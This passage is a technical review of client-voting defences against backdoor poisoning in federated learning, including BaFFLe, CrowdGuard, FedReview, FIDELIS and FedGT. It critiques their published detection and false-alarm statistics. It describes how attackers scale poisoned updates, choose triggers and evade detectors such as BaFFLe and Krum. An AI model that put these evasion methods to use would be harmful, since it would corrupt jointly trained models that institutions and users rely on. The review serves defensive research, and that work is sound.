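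The two early backdoors had little lasting effect. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy dropped sharply within a round. The pattern was similar but less marked on FEMNIST, where the model learned more slowly. Once turned on, BaFFLe caught every attack on CIFAR-10 and all but one on FEMNIST. Andreina and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this experiment, although false alarms are the main risk when a model is still improving quickly.

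BaFFLe's experiment included early attacks to test what happens when the first models are not trustworthy. However, with a window of 20, the history at round 530 went back only to about round 509, more than 200 rounds after the last poisoned round. The experiment therefore supports starting BaFFLe late when early attacks are rare, but it does not show how BaFFLe performs when the history contains poisoned models.

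### How strong is the claim of 100% detection?

Three attacks in each of five runs make 15 attacks per setting. Andreina and colleagues give no confidence interval for the miss rate, but it is easy to calculate one. If BaFFLe misses a share *m* of attacks, and the attacks are independent, the chance that it catches all 15 is $(1-m)^{15}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

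A defence that missed 18% of attacks would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching every attack tested, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 18%.

There may have been fewer than 15 attacks. A miss rate of 10% appears several times in the published results, which is impossible with 15 attacks because one miss would give 6.7% and two would give 13.3%. That rate and the published standard deviations fit ten attacks per setting, or two in each of five runs. The false-alarm rates for windows of 10 and 20 are all multiples of 1/140, which fits 28 clean rounds per run. Two attacks and 28 clean rounds add up to the 30 rounds in which the defence was on. Perhaps one of the three attacks in each run was not scored. With ten attacks, the upper bound rises to 26%.

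Pooling the three CIFAR-10 splits gives 30 or 45 attacks without a miss and lowers the bound to between 6% and 10%. But the attacker planted the same backdoor every time, with a striped wall as the trigger, so the bound applies only to repetitions of that attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also used green cars and cars with racing stripes as triggers, and Möllering tested defences against all three. In one example from Möllering's thesis, the server's test stopped the racing-stripe backdoor but not the green-car one. Andreina and colleagues report results only for the striped wall, the rarest of the three triggers, which appears in 12 pictures, compared with 30 for green cars.

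The small number of clean rounds also weakens the false-alarm claim. The highest rate at the chosen window, 4.3%, comes from 6 false alarms in 140 clean rounds, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. FEMNIST had no false alarms in 140 rounds, which gives an upper bound of about 2%. The real uncertainty is larger because rounds within a run share a model and most of their history, so they are not fully independent.

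The choice of window also makes the reported error rates somewhat optimistic. Andreina and colleagues picked a window of 20 because it best balanced the two error rates, then reported the rates from those same experiments. A fairer test would have fixed the window first and then measured the error rates in new runs.

Two of BaFFLe's results fall short of 100% detection. One is the missed FEMNIST attack in the early-training experiment. In the other, a comparison of ordinary and adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, the clients alone missed 11.1% of the ordinary attacks, presumably one in nine, when the server held 1% of the data. The main experiment has a miss rate of zero for the same split. One version of the paper mentions a quorum of six instead of five for the comparison, which might explain the difference.

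The results are good evidence that BaFFLe usually detects model replacement in a mature model, since a defence that caught only half of these attacks would almost never catch ten out of ten. The sample is too small, however, to show that BaFFLe always detects them.

### Conditions left untested

BaFFLe's experiments did not include trigger patterns. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) tested BaFFLe against attacks with a fixed trigger, which succeeded more than 45% of the time on average. In the image tests, however, the attacks began after only ten rounds of training, long before the model was mature.

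The clients' data were also only moderately skewed. If the experimenters divided each CIFAR-10 class separately among the 100 clients, a client had about a 3% chance of having no pictures of a given class and about a 20% chance of having fewer than ten. Most validators could therefore judge most classes. Greater skew would leave more validators unable to judge them, and it may also help the attacker. *Buffer is All You Need* (2025) found that backdoor attacks succeeded more often as skew increased, unless its own defence was used.

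Andreina and colleagues also did not try models larger than ResNet18, which is small enough for a validator to download 20 copies. At four bytes per weight, 20 copies of a model with a billion weights would take 80 GB before compression. It is unclear whether a backdoor in a much larger model would disturb the error rates of other classes as much, since such a model may have more room to learn the backdoor separately.

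The biggest gap in BaFFLe's experiments is the lack of a test of long training under attack. The attacker struck three times within 11 rounds in the main experiment and about a dozen times in the early-training experiment. Möllering's thesis used a much longer attack, with a poisoned update in every tenth round for about 3,000 rounds, or about 300 attempts per run. Its best feedback loop detected 80% of them, so around 60 poisoned models got through in each run. BaFFLe has a better outlier test, but its task was also easier because the model was more mature and there were far fewer attacks, so the improvement from 80% to 100% detection cannot be credited to the new test alone.

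A malicious client that stays in a pool of 100 would get about 300 chances to attack in 3,000 rounds. If BaFFLe missed 1% of those attacks, about three would succeed. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the experiments would have needed about 300 attacks in a row, all detected.

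## The case for testing individual updates instead

When validators reject a round, BaFFLe discards the honest contributors' updates along with the attacker's, and nobody learns who the attacker was. Critics attribute both problems to testing the average of the updates. They also argue that averaging may dilute a backdoor too much for anyone to notice it. They propose testing updates one at a time, or in small groups, and leaving the bad ones out of the average.

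### What the average conceals

In BaFFLe's experiments, model replacement exposed the validators to the whole backdoor at once. If an attacker instead submits poisoned updates without enlarging them, the backdoor can build up over hundreds of rounds. Each new global model then differs only slightly from the one before, and BaFFLe's validators measure only that difference, so they have much less to detect. A validator who received the attacker's own model could examine the complete backdoor in the first round.

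Such an attacker is also the reason to identify who is responsible. Zhao and colleagues argue that even reliably detecting poisoning in the finished model would not save the training if nobody could identify the attacker. Rieger and colleagues add that a defence that cannot exclude attackers has to stop every attack.

### Small groups with three evaluators each

In 2019, before BaFFLe, Zhao and colleagues published a scheme in which clients test sub-models, each the average of a group of updates. They write that every client would ideally test every update, but the downloads would be far too large. In their experiments, 50 of 100 clients contribute in each round, the server makes ten sub-models from five updates each, and three clients evaluate each sub-model. No client evaluates a sub-model that contains its own update.

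Grouping creates a dilemma for an attacker who enlarges an update. With 50 contributors and δ = 1, model replacement requires a factor of 50. In a group of five, that update is ten times too large and ruins the sub-model, so any evaluator can see the damage. With a factor of five, the sub-model works normally and contains the whole backdoor. But it is one of ten sub-models in the final average, so the global model moves only a tenth of the way toward the attacker's model. Zhao and colleagues tested a factor of ten with groups of different sizes. The attacker achieved high accuracy on both the backdoor and the main task only when the group contained exactly ten updates.

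For each class, an evaluator reports only whether the sub-model still classifies it correctly. A count of correct answers would give the server more information, but a malicious evaluator could report a huge count for a poisoned sub-model.

At the start of each round, clients tell the server which classes they hold in sufficient numbers, for example more than 100 pictures of cars. The server then finds evaluators for each class of each sub-model. A client that holds the digits 1, 3 and 4 can cover all three. The server makes only as many sub-models as there are contributors who hold the rarest class. If only four contributors have pictures of trucks, the server forms four large groups instead of ten small ones. The server also learns from these reports roughly what each client's data contain, and a malicious client could claim to hold a class in order to be chosen as an evaluator.

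A single evaluator may be mistaken, so one report does not remove a sub-model but shrinks its weight in the average. If *e* clients evaluate a sub-model and *r* of them report it, the weight becomes

$$c = \max\left(v - \frac{4v(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2},\ 0\right)$$

where *v* is the weight after a single report, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.5. With three evaluators, one report gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Two reports give 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which the formula replaces with zero, so the second report removes the sub-model. With five evaluators, two reports would leave a weight of 0.28 and a third would remove it.

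The formula makes sense only after somebody has reported a problem with a sub-model. With *r* = 0 it also gives −1.5, which would remove every sub-model that nobody had reported. Those sub-models presumably keep their full weight of 1.

In a test with ten sub-models, one of them poisoned, a weight of 0.75 did not stop the attack. A weight of 0.5 reduced backdoor accuracy to about 15%, and a second report reduced it to about 10%. One honest evaluator out of three could therefore provide most of the reduction, if that evaluator noticed a problem.

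Evaluators check only whether the sub-model handles ordinary images of each class, so they will notice a label swap but may miss a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary images. Zhao and colleagues also left out trigger patterns because they argued that an attacker cannot alter an honest client's inputs. The sticker on the stop sign in *BadNets* is a counterexample, because anyone can put a sticker on a sign. Zhao and colleagues tested the group size, the penalty and the privacy noise separately, but they reported no overall rate of missed attacks or false alarms.

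### How a CrowdGuard client inspects a model

Rieger and colleagues presented CrowdGuard at the NDSS security symposium in 2024. They assume that attackers will always try to keep a model's final answers normal on ordinary images. To make the model respond to a trigger, however, an attacker has to change some of the neurons in its hidden layers. Rieger and colleagues argue that nobody can disguise those changes in every layer at once without weakening the backdoor. A CrowdGuard client therefore examines each contributor's model separately, checking the outputs of all its layers.

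The client runs each of its own images through the old global model and through each contributor's new model. For every layer, it measures how far the new model's outputs are from the old model's, using both Euclidean distance, which captures changes of size, and cosine distance, which captures changes of direction.

These distances alone do not separate poisoned models from honest ones, so the client compares them with the distance for its own new model, which it knows to be honest. Let $d_m$ be the distance for contributor *m*'s model and $d_j$ the distance for the client's own. The client computes

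$$h_m = \pm\left(\frac{d_m}{d_j} - 1\right)^2$$

with a plus sign if the ratio is above 1 and a minus sign if it is below. Suppose one image moves a layer's outputs by 0.20 in the client's own model, by 0.22 in another honest model and by 0.36 in a poisoned one. The ratios are 1.1 and 1.8, and the scores are 0.01 and 0.64. Before squaring, the poisoned model's excess was eight times the honest model's, and now it is 64 times as large.

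The client averages these scores over its images, separately for each class and layer. The network for CIFAR-10 has five hidden layers and an output layer, so a client with images of all ten classes gets 60 numbers for each model. Principal component analysis then reduces these to one number per model by finding the weighted combination that varies most between models. In the experiments by Rieger and colleagues, this number usually captured more than 80% of the variation.

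If all the models are honest, their values should be spread similarly above and below the median. If nine out of 20 are poisoned, the median still falls among the honest ones, but the values on one side will extend much further from it. The client compares the two sides with three statistical tests, each at the 1% significance level. A t-test compares the average distance from the median, Levene's test compares how much the distances vary, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the full distributions. The client also uses two rules to check for isolated outliers, which the other tests can miss because they hardly affect an average.

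If any test is positive, the client divides the models into two clusters, discards the smaller one and repeats the analysis on the rest. It stops when no test is positive or when it has removed nearly half of the models. In one example with 20 clients, two rounds removed all the poisoned models. Repetition helps when the attackers differ. Rieger and colleagues had one group of attackers poison 10% of their training data and another group 30%, and CrowdGuard still detected all the attackers.

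The client runs the whole procedure separately for the two kinds of distance, and votes against any model that fails either one.

### Combining the votes

Each client sends the server a list with one vote per model. Deciding on each model by simple majority would be fragile. If nine of 20 clients are malicious and vote to accept the poisoned models, the 11 honest clients can reject a poisoned model only if all of them vote correctly. If one makes a mistake, the vote is tied at ten to ten and the poisoned model is accepted.

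CrowdGuard's server compares whole lists instead. It first divides the lists into two clusters by similarity and discards the smaller one, which should contain the crudely falsified lists. It then picks the most common remaining list and applies it to all the models. This second step is set to group only identical lists, so the result is always a list that at least one client submitted.

Rieger and colleagues compared this with simpler rules. When the malicious clients voted to accept everything and one honest client missed one poisoned model, simple majority voting caught 88.9% of the poisoned models, or eight out of nine. With two such mistakes, it caught 77.8%. Each of CrowdGuard's two steps failed in at least one scenario when used alone, but together they caught every poisoned model in all five scenarios.

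### Enclaves

To keep the models private, CrowdGuard inspects them inside an enclave, a sealed program in a trusted execution environment on each client's machine. Before sending any models, the server checks remotely that the enclave runs the right code. The server also works in an enclave, which the clients check, so even the server's operator cannot read the updates.

An enclave cannot verify that its owner has given it genuine data. A malicious client can produce a false vote by supplying false images, so the server still needs to filter the votes.

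The scheme's privacy depends on the enclaves keeping their data secret, and researchers have repeatedly extracted data from enclaves by observing side effects such as memory use. Rieger and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope. They note that known attacks leak fewer than 100 bytes per second, which is negligible compared with the size of a model. At that rate, leaking a 10 MB model would take more than a day, but leaking an encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long, could take a third of a second. A stolen key could let an attacker imitate an enclave or read models in transit. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point to published countermeasures.

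### CrowdGuard's results

In the standard test, 20 clients each held 2,560 images from CIFAR-10, and different clients had different classes. Nine of them planted a semantic backdoor while training their models to stay close to the old global model. CrowdGuard rejected all nine poisoned models and accepted all 11 honest ones.

Rieger and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. CrowdGuard made no mistakes with label swaps, trigger patterns, two backdoors at once, MNIST handwritten digits, or 49 attackers among 100 clients. It also made none when ten clients, four of them malicious, each held one class.

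CrowdGuard failed only in the first round of training from a random start. According to the paper's text, it accepted every model in that round, including the poisoned ones, but the results table lists 100% detection and 100% false alarms, which would mean that it rejected every model. Either way, it could not tell poisoned models from clean ones. The backdoor did not take hold in the untrained model, and CrowdGuard made no mistakes from the next round on. This is a clear advantage over BaFFLe, which needs a mature model.

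Rieger and colleagues also compared several defences over a single round of the standard test. The median defence uses the middle value of each weight instead of the average, and Krum keeps only the model closest to its neighbours.

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 61.5% |
| Median | 0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 61.2% |
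| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |

The median stopped the backdoor only by reducing the model to guessing among ten classes. Zhao's scheme did worse than no defence. Rieger and colleagues explain that the scheme relies on attacks lowering accuracy, and this one did not. The clients' data probably made matters worse. If 20 clients were spread evenly over ten classes, only two held each class, too few to provide three evaluators. Models trained on one class also tend to do badly on the others, so the evaluators may have penalised honest sub-models and increased the attackers' share of the average.

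However, the gap between 80% and 100% is weak evidence, because it may come from a single picture. Every backdoor accuracy in the comparison is 0%, 80% or 100%, which would fit a test set of only five pictures. In a separate test on a less mature model, BaFFle also let the backdoor through.

CrowdGuard has been tested against a much wider range of attacks than BaFFLe, but the same team designed the defence, chose the attacks and ran the tests. The 20 models in a round all start from the same global model, so a perfect score on them is weaker evidence than 20 independent successes. The global model was only 62% accurate, whereas BaFFLe's main experiment used one above 90%.

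### FedReview and FIDELIS

CrowdGuard's clients look inside the models. Two later schemes also let clients vote on individual updates but use simpler tests.

*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) appoints reviewers from among the clients that did not train in the current round. Each reviewer receives every update, adds each one to the global model, and uses its own data to calculate the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. It then ranks the updates from worst to best and estimates how many are poisoned. The server takes the median of these estimates. If the median is two, for example, each reviewer's two worst updates get one vote each, and the server removes the two updates with the most votes.

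A reviewer estimates the number of poisoned updates by counting the losses that exceed the median by more than the median distance from it. About half of all losses are further from the median than that, so if they are spread evenly on both sides, about a quarter lie above the cut-off even when every client is honest. A reviewer of ten honest updates would therefore report two or three as poisoned. These false reports seem to have done little damage in the experiments. With no attackers, FedReview reached 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as plain averaging.

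Zheng and colleagues tested FedReview by making 20% of the clients malicious and having them submit the reverse of the average update, enlarged five times. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10% with plain averaging but only to 84.6% with FedReview. However, this attack aimed to ruin the model rather than plant a backdoor. A ruined model has a high loss on everyone's data, while a careful backdoor leaves the loss on ordinary data almost unchanged, so these results are little evidence of how well FedReview works against backdoors.

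*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) removes the central server. Clients publish their updates on a blockchain, a shared record that no single client controls, and every client votes on every update. An update needs more than half of the votes to be included in the average.

The clients test each update on a public dataset rather than on their private data. They record how the model's weights would change if it trained on the public data, calculate 45 summary statistics from those changes, and pass them to a "judge model", an outlier detector that classifies the update as normal or anomalous. Every client trains a candidate judge on the public data, and the clients choose one by encrypted vote. All honest clients then apply the same judge to the same data, so they should reach the same verdict. The vote protects against dishonest clients, but it adds none of the varied private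 evidence that was BaFFLe's reason for involving clients.

Carney and colleagues tested FIDELIS on photographs of cats and dogs, with a quarter of the clients relabelling some of their dogs as cats. The judge caught about 95% to 100% of the poisoned updates for most of the training. Its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was mostly between 70% and 75%. If both figures held at once, around four in ten of the updates the judge rejected came from honest clients. The global model stayed above 98% accuracy with up to 35% malicious clients. But the experiment started from a network already trained to recognise images, which can easily tell cats from dogs, so high accuracy alone does not show that the voting helped.

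### Access to the updates is not enough

A server that can read every update could try to detect the poisoned ones itself, without asking clients to vote. Dao and colleagues tested six detectors that work this way on CIFAR-10, against attackers who controlled 10% of the clients. When the attackers used a fixed trigger pattern, four of the six caught fewer than 40% of the poisoned updates. The best, a variant of Krum, caught 83%, but the experimenters had told it how many updates were poisoned in each round. Another, BackdoorIndicator, caught 67%, but nearly nine in ten of the updates it flagged were honest. Detectors that compare updates with each other tend to flag honest ones when clients' data differ, and *FedSurrogate* (2026) proposes a defence meant to reduce these false alarms.

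All six detectors failed against IBA, an attack that adjusts the trigger during training. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when BackdoorIndicator flagged 99% of the poisoned updates. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers of this kind could fool the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. Such a trigger partly exploits weaknesses that a clean model already has, so removing poisoned updates cannot fully stop it, whoever does the testing.

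Dao and colleagues tested neither CrowdGuard nor BaFFLe, so their results are not evidence against voting by clients. The results do weaken the general claim that testing individual updates exposes backdoors that are hidden in the average. The case for testing individual updates depends on how good the test is, and so far only CrowdGuard's has strong published results against subtle backdoors.

### Naming culprits or hiding updates

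Any scheme that identifies attackers faces the trade-off between security and privacy that Xhemrishi and colleagues described. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which stronger privacy often leaves a filter with less information.

The schemes above differ in who can see individual updates. In Zhao's scheme, the server reads every update, and other clients see only group averages with random noise added. FedReview shows complete updates to the reviewers, who are strangers the client has no particular reason to trust. FIDELIS makes them available to every client. Only CrowdGuard hides individual updates from both the server's operator and the other clients, and it needs special hardware.

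FedGT's overlapping groups offer a compromise. Xhemrishi and colleagues put 15 clients into eight groups of four and let the server see only the sum of each group's updates. Some overlaps would reveal a single client's update. If one group contained clients A, B and C and another only A and B, the server could subtract one sum from the other to get C's update. To prevent this, they chose the groups using the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantees that any combination of the eight sums involves at least four clients. Each client therefore has the same privacy as under secure aggregation with four participants instead of 15.

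In one experiment, five of the 15 clients relabelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model mistook 38% of horses for deer. The more effective of FedGT's two versions reduced this to 5%, but the server also excluded honest clients, which lowered main-task accuracy from 78.1% to 76.5%. The server needed 100 labelled images of its own. It judged the groups by how well they recognised horses, whereas a real server would first have to find out which class was under attack.

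*VeilFL* (2026) can hold clients accountable for repeatedly submitting updates that exceed a size limit. Clients take part anonymously, and several servers that do not cooperate with each other hold fragments of every update. The servers use a check called PINE to confirm that an update is within the limit without revealing it, and the system never opens an accepted update. This avoids the trade-off for enlarged updates, but a backdoor in an update of ordinary size would pass.

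Identifying a malicious client also helps in later rounds only if that client keeps the same identity. The detector in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which examines each client's update on the server, requires every client to keep the same pseudonym throughout. Zheng and colleagues instead assume that clients can drop out and rejoin under new identification numbers. In that case, excluding a malicious client achieves little beyond the current round.

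### The cost, and who can afford it

A CrowdGuard client took 29.5 seconds on average to inspect 20 models, including 19.7 seconds to run the client's images through them. The same work took 18.1 seconds outside the enclave and 12.8 with a graphics card. These delays are short compared with training time, but Rieger and colleagues measured them on a server with 512 GB of memory, and a phone would take much longer.

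Downloads are a bigger obstacle. With 20 clients and models of about 10 MB, each CrowdGuard client receives about 200 MB per round, roughly the size of the history a BaFFLe validator needs. But CrowdGuard's validators need every contributor's model, so their downloads grow with the number of clients, while BaFFLe's history stays the same size. In a round with 6,500 phones, like those that trained Google's Japanese keyboard, each phone would have to download 65 GB, and the total would exceed 400 TB. The server could reduce the total by asking only a few phones to validate, but each of them would still have to download 65 GB. Rieger and colleagues point out that a small sample of validators is also not guaranteed to have an honest majority.

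Zhao's scheme sends much less data because the evaluators receive only a few sub-models and no history. In the experiment with 50 contributors, each of ten 3.67 MB sub-models went to three evaluators, for a total of 110 MB per round. The scheme reduces the data by averaging the updates in groups, which brings back some of the dilution that individual testing is supposed to avoid.

Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for a small number of institutions, such as hospitals that train a model together. Hospitals can run servers with enclaves and exchange a few gigabytes per round, and an excluded hospital cannot easily return under another name. Many phones also contain suitable hardware, but manufacturers restrict which programs can use it.

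## False alarms when clients hold different data

An honest client can vote to reject a clean model because it tests the model only on its own images, which may be few or unlike most other clients' images, and cannot tell whether a change in error rates came from an attack. BaFFLe relies on the quorum to outweigh such mistakes. How well that works depends on how often honest clients make them and whether they make them in the same rounds.

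### Why an honest client rejects a clean model

Error rates measured on small datasets are noisy. An average client in BaFFLe's CIFAR-10 experiments had about 50 images per class, so one extra mistake on a car raises the error rate for cars by about two percentage points. *VARS-FL* (2026) gives some idea of how much data a more reliable judgement needs. It selects clients to train a detector of attacks on connected devices, ranking them by how much they reduce the loss on a validation set. The ranking still worked with a small validation set of 150 examples for each of 15 classes, about three times as many per class as BaFFLe's average client had. The paper concludes that the mix of classes matters little if the set is large enough to distinguish real changes in loss from sampling noise.

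A client that lacks a class will mostly miss attacks on it, but a client with very little data can also be too sensitive. Suppose a client has 20 images, and the model's mistakes on them have not changed for many rounds. Every error-variation vector in its history is then zero, so the average distance between them is also zero, and the LOF formula divides by that distance. If the next model labels one image differently, the score is infinite, or enormous if the program adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the client rejects the model. Andreina and colleagues do not explain how BaFFLe handles this case.

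A new model can be worse for a client even when it has no backdoor. An update trained mostly on images of cars may improve the model for clients with cars and harm it for clients with birds. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) gives this as the reason not to require every update to maintain accuracy on a shared test set. BaFFLe reduces the effect because its validators test ten updates averaged together, but a round's contributors can still happen to have many cars and few birds. A validator with mostly birds would then correctly find that the model had become worse but wrongly suspect a backdoor. Early in training, even a balanced round can change the error rates sharply, so BaFFLe waits for the model to mature.

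The threshold, which is the mean of the last five LOF scores, adds false alarms of its own. If clean scores fluctuate symmetrically around a stable level, a new one will exceed that mean half the time. LOF scores tend to have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean up and makes it somewhat harder to exceed. For an exponential distribution, a standard example of such a tail, the chance is

$$\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^5 \approx 0.40$$

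Spectral, a different detector with a similar rule, gives every client's update an anomaly score and flags the updates that score above the round's average. Zhang, Xue and colleagues tested it with ten honest clients and no attacker, in 30 combinations of dataset, training round and data distribution, in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*. Spectral flagged between three and six of the ten clients each time, and four on average.

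BaFFLe's published false-alarm rates are much lower than this reasoning predicts. Even the server, which had no quorum to correct its mistakes, rejected fewer than 20% of clean CIFAR-10 models, and with the largest share of FEMNIST data it rejected none. If every clean model had a 40% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 140 clean rounds without a false alarm would be practically impossible. Perhaps the experiments used a more lenient threshold than the paper describes, or the scores kept falling as training settled. Measuring how often single validators reject clean models would show whether the published rates can be trusted for the rule as written.

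### How the quorum corrects individual mistakes

Suppose that all ten validators are honest and that each wrongly rejects a clean model with probability *p*, independently of the others. With a quorum of *q*, the chance that the server discards the model is

$$P = \sum_{j=q}^{10} \binom{10}{j} p^j (1-p)^{10-j}$$

| One validator's false-alarm rate | Clean rounds lost, quorum of five | Clean rounds lost, quorum of seven |
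|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 15% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 62% | 17% |

The quorum works very well when individual validators rarely raise false alarms, but badly when they often do. Doubling each validator's false alarm rate from 15% to 30% makes the server reject 15 times as many clean rounds. At 50%, the rate that a symmetric fluctuation around the mean would produce, a quorum of five rejects clean models more often than a single validator does.

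On CIFAR-10, BaFFLe's clients wrongly rejected 2.1% to 2.9% of clean rounds. If validators raised false alarms independently, each would have to do so in just under 20% of clean rounds to produce that rate.

### Why honest clients err together

The errors are unlikely to be independent. If a round's contributors had few pictures of birds, every validator with many pictures of birds is likely to see more mistakes.

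Suppose that in nine rounds out of ten, each validator wrongly rejects the model 10% of the time. In the remaining rounds, the contributors' data are lopsided and each validator rejects it 60% of the time. The average rate is 15% per validator. If that rate applied in every round, five or more of the ten validators would reject the model in about 1% of clean rounds, and the server would lose those rounds. With the uneven rates, five or more reject it in 0.2% of ordinary rounds and 83% of lopsided ones, so the server loses about 8.5% of clean rounds.

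More validators would not help in this example. With 100 validators and a quorum of 50, the server would hardly ever reject an ordinary round, but it would reject 98% of the lopsided ones and lose almost 10% of all rounds. Adding validators averages out mistakes that differ between clients, but it makes a false alarm more likely when most clients tend to make the same mistake.

Clients with similar data are also likely to make the same mistakes. In *FLShield*, Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in a scheme where clients test blends of several updates. They divided clients into ten groups, each with a different dominant class. When validating clients reported only the overall change in loss for each blend, some clients' results resembled those of their own group and differed from everyone else's.

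Even modest agreement among validators can raise the rate at which they reject clean models. Suppose the ten validators form five pairs with nearly identical data, and each pair always votes alike. A quorum of five then requires three pairs to be wrong. With an individual false-alarm rate of 15%, this happens in 2.7% of clean rounds, which is within the range that BaFFLe's clients produced. Independent validators with a higher error rate would produce the same figure, so the match does not prove that BaFFLe's validators were correlated. Publishing how many validators rejected each clean model, along with each validator's own error rate, would show whether they were.

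### BaFFLe on even and uneven data

Zhang and colleagues compared BaFFLe with their own detector on both IID and non-IID data. Their server runs every client's model on 100 clean test examples from each class and measures how far apart the model's outputs are for each pair of examples. The resulting table of distances describes how the model groups the examples. The server compares the clients' tables using LOF and removes clients whose tables are unusual. It then repeats the calculation, because several similar attackers can make one another look normal until some of them are removed. The server usually treats a client as an outlier if its LOF is above 1.5, which is a more lenient threshold than a mean, but it can lower the threshold if attackers appear to remain.

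The method therefore needs access to each client's model and a clean set of labelled data at the server, neither of which BaFFLe needs.

The comparison used ten clients and five datasets, three of images and two of text. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 settings for each dataset and type of data distribution, varying the share of attackers from zero to 40% and attacking after 10, 20 or 30 rounds. BaFFLe used a quorum of five. Since BaFFLe gives one verdict per round, they converted their own results to the same form. On average, their detector's F1 score was 15% higher than BaFFLe's on IID data and 20% higher on non-IID data.

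Zhang and colleagues do not give separate false-alarm and miss rates for BaFFLe, and the F1 score is a poor substitute:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{attacks caught}}{2 \cdot \text{attacks caught} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

Only three of the 15 settings had no attacker, so a detector that rejected every model would catch all 12 attacks, raise three false alarms and score 24/27, or 0.89. If the paper's own detector was close to perfect and the 20% is a difference in percentage points, BaFFLe scored about 0.8 on non-IID data. That could mean four misses and no false alarms, or two misses and three false alarms. The result shows that BaFFLe did somewhat worse on non-IID data, but not whether it missed more attacks or raised more false alarms.

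Their other measurements suggest that uneven data made little difference. With attackers poisoning every round, BaFFLe lowered the attacks' success by 25.9% on IID data and 25.1% on non-IID data. In a test with 20 clients sorting questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, models trained with BaFFLe were less accurate than those trained with the rival detector, by 4.0 to 5.7 percentage points on IID data and 3.3 to 4.6 points on non-IID data. BaFFLe loses a round of training each time it rejects a model, so if uneven data had caused many more false alarms, we would expect a wider accuracy gap on non-IID data, but the gap was slightly narrower. However, these models were also immature, and many of the rejections were presumably correct.

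### How uneven is a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9?

Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice and set the Dirichlet parameter to 0.9. One way to see how mild this is is to draw two images at random from the same client and ask how likely they are to belong to the same class. If a client's mix of ten classes comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α for every class, the average chance is

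$$\frac{\alpha + 1}{10\alpha + 1}$$

| A client's data | Chance that two images share a class |
|---|---|
| Ten classes in equal parts | 10% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.9 | 19% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 25% |
| Half from one class, half spread over the other nine | 28% |
| Two classes in equal parts | 50% |
| One class | 100% |

A parameter of 0.9 produces a split much closer to even than to one where each client has only one or two classes. The amount of data also matters. Each of the ten clients had about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, ten times as many as in BaFFLe's experiments, so even a class that made up 1% of a client's data would contribute about 50 images.

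Neither team tested BaFFLe on anything like the bottom two rows. To see what might happen there, suppose each of 100 clients has images of only one class, with ten clients per class. The chance that no contributor in a round has images of cars is about 33%, so about three of the ten classes are typically missing from a round. The model gets worse at these classes and recovers when clients with those classes next contribute. A validator with only car images would see its error rate rise and fall.

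These swings do not necessarily cause more false alarms. They enter the validator's history, so the validator would come to accept large changes as normal and could miss an attack that caused a change of the same size. False alarms would increase mainly when a swing was larger than those in the history window, and validators holding data from the same class would then raise them together. Strong skew may therefore do more harm through missed attacks than through false alarms.

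Other defences have struggled with skewed data, but most of them inspect updates, so their results do not directly show how BaFFLe would perform. On strongly non-IID data, *FedSurrogate* wrongly flags fewer than 10% of honest clients, compared with 31% to 32% for the closest rival that stops attacks about as well. *FLAME* (2021), which clusters updates, varied how many of each client's images came from one assigned class, from none to all of them. When the data were very uneven, it no longer detected the poisoned models, but its other protections kept backdoor accuracy at zero.

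The kind of skew also matters. *Buffer is All You Need* reports that attack success rates against FLTrust, a defence that relies on clean data at the server, ranged from 0.46% to 48.01% under different kinds of skew. Few of the defences it compared worked well under more than two kinds. A good result with one Dirichlet parameter is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work when clients' photographs differ in quality or their datasets differ in size.

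*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences in federated learning without a server, where clients exchange models with their neighbours. One, UBAR, excludes neighbours' models that fail an acceptance test. On traffic signs, the accuracy of the worst-off honest client under UBAR was 93% to 94% with IID data but only 80% to 83% when clients held different data (Dirichlet parameter 0.5). In a separate test on recognising physical activity from phone sensors, Bouchiha and colleagues attribute a drop to 76% to UBAR's high false-alarm rate. Attackers were present in both tests, so disagreement between honest clients was not the only possible cause.

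Excluding an honest client sometimes helps. On the medical image collection ISIC2019, Xhemrishi and colleagues found that FedGT removed some honest clients whose data biased them towards one label, and that this reduced the success of a label-swap attack more than removing only the attackers did. Kabir and colleagues sometimes got a better model than they would have by removing exactly the attackers, because their scheme also filters out honest updates that generalise poorly. BaFFLe benefits less from such exclusions because it discards the whole round.

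### Letting clients abstain

A BaFFLe validator has to vote for or against the model, even if it has no images of the relevant class. Letting validators abstain would require changing the quorum, because if six of ten abstained, the other four could never reach a quorum of five. A smaller vote is also less reliable. If validators vote independently and each has a 15% false-alarm rate, five voters with a quorum of three would reject 2.7% of clean rounds, compared with 1% for ten voters with a quorum of five. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by matching evaluators to the classes they hold.

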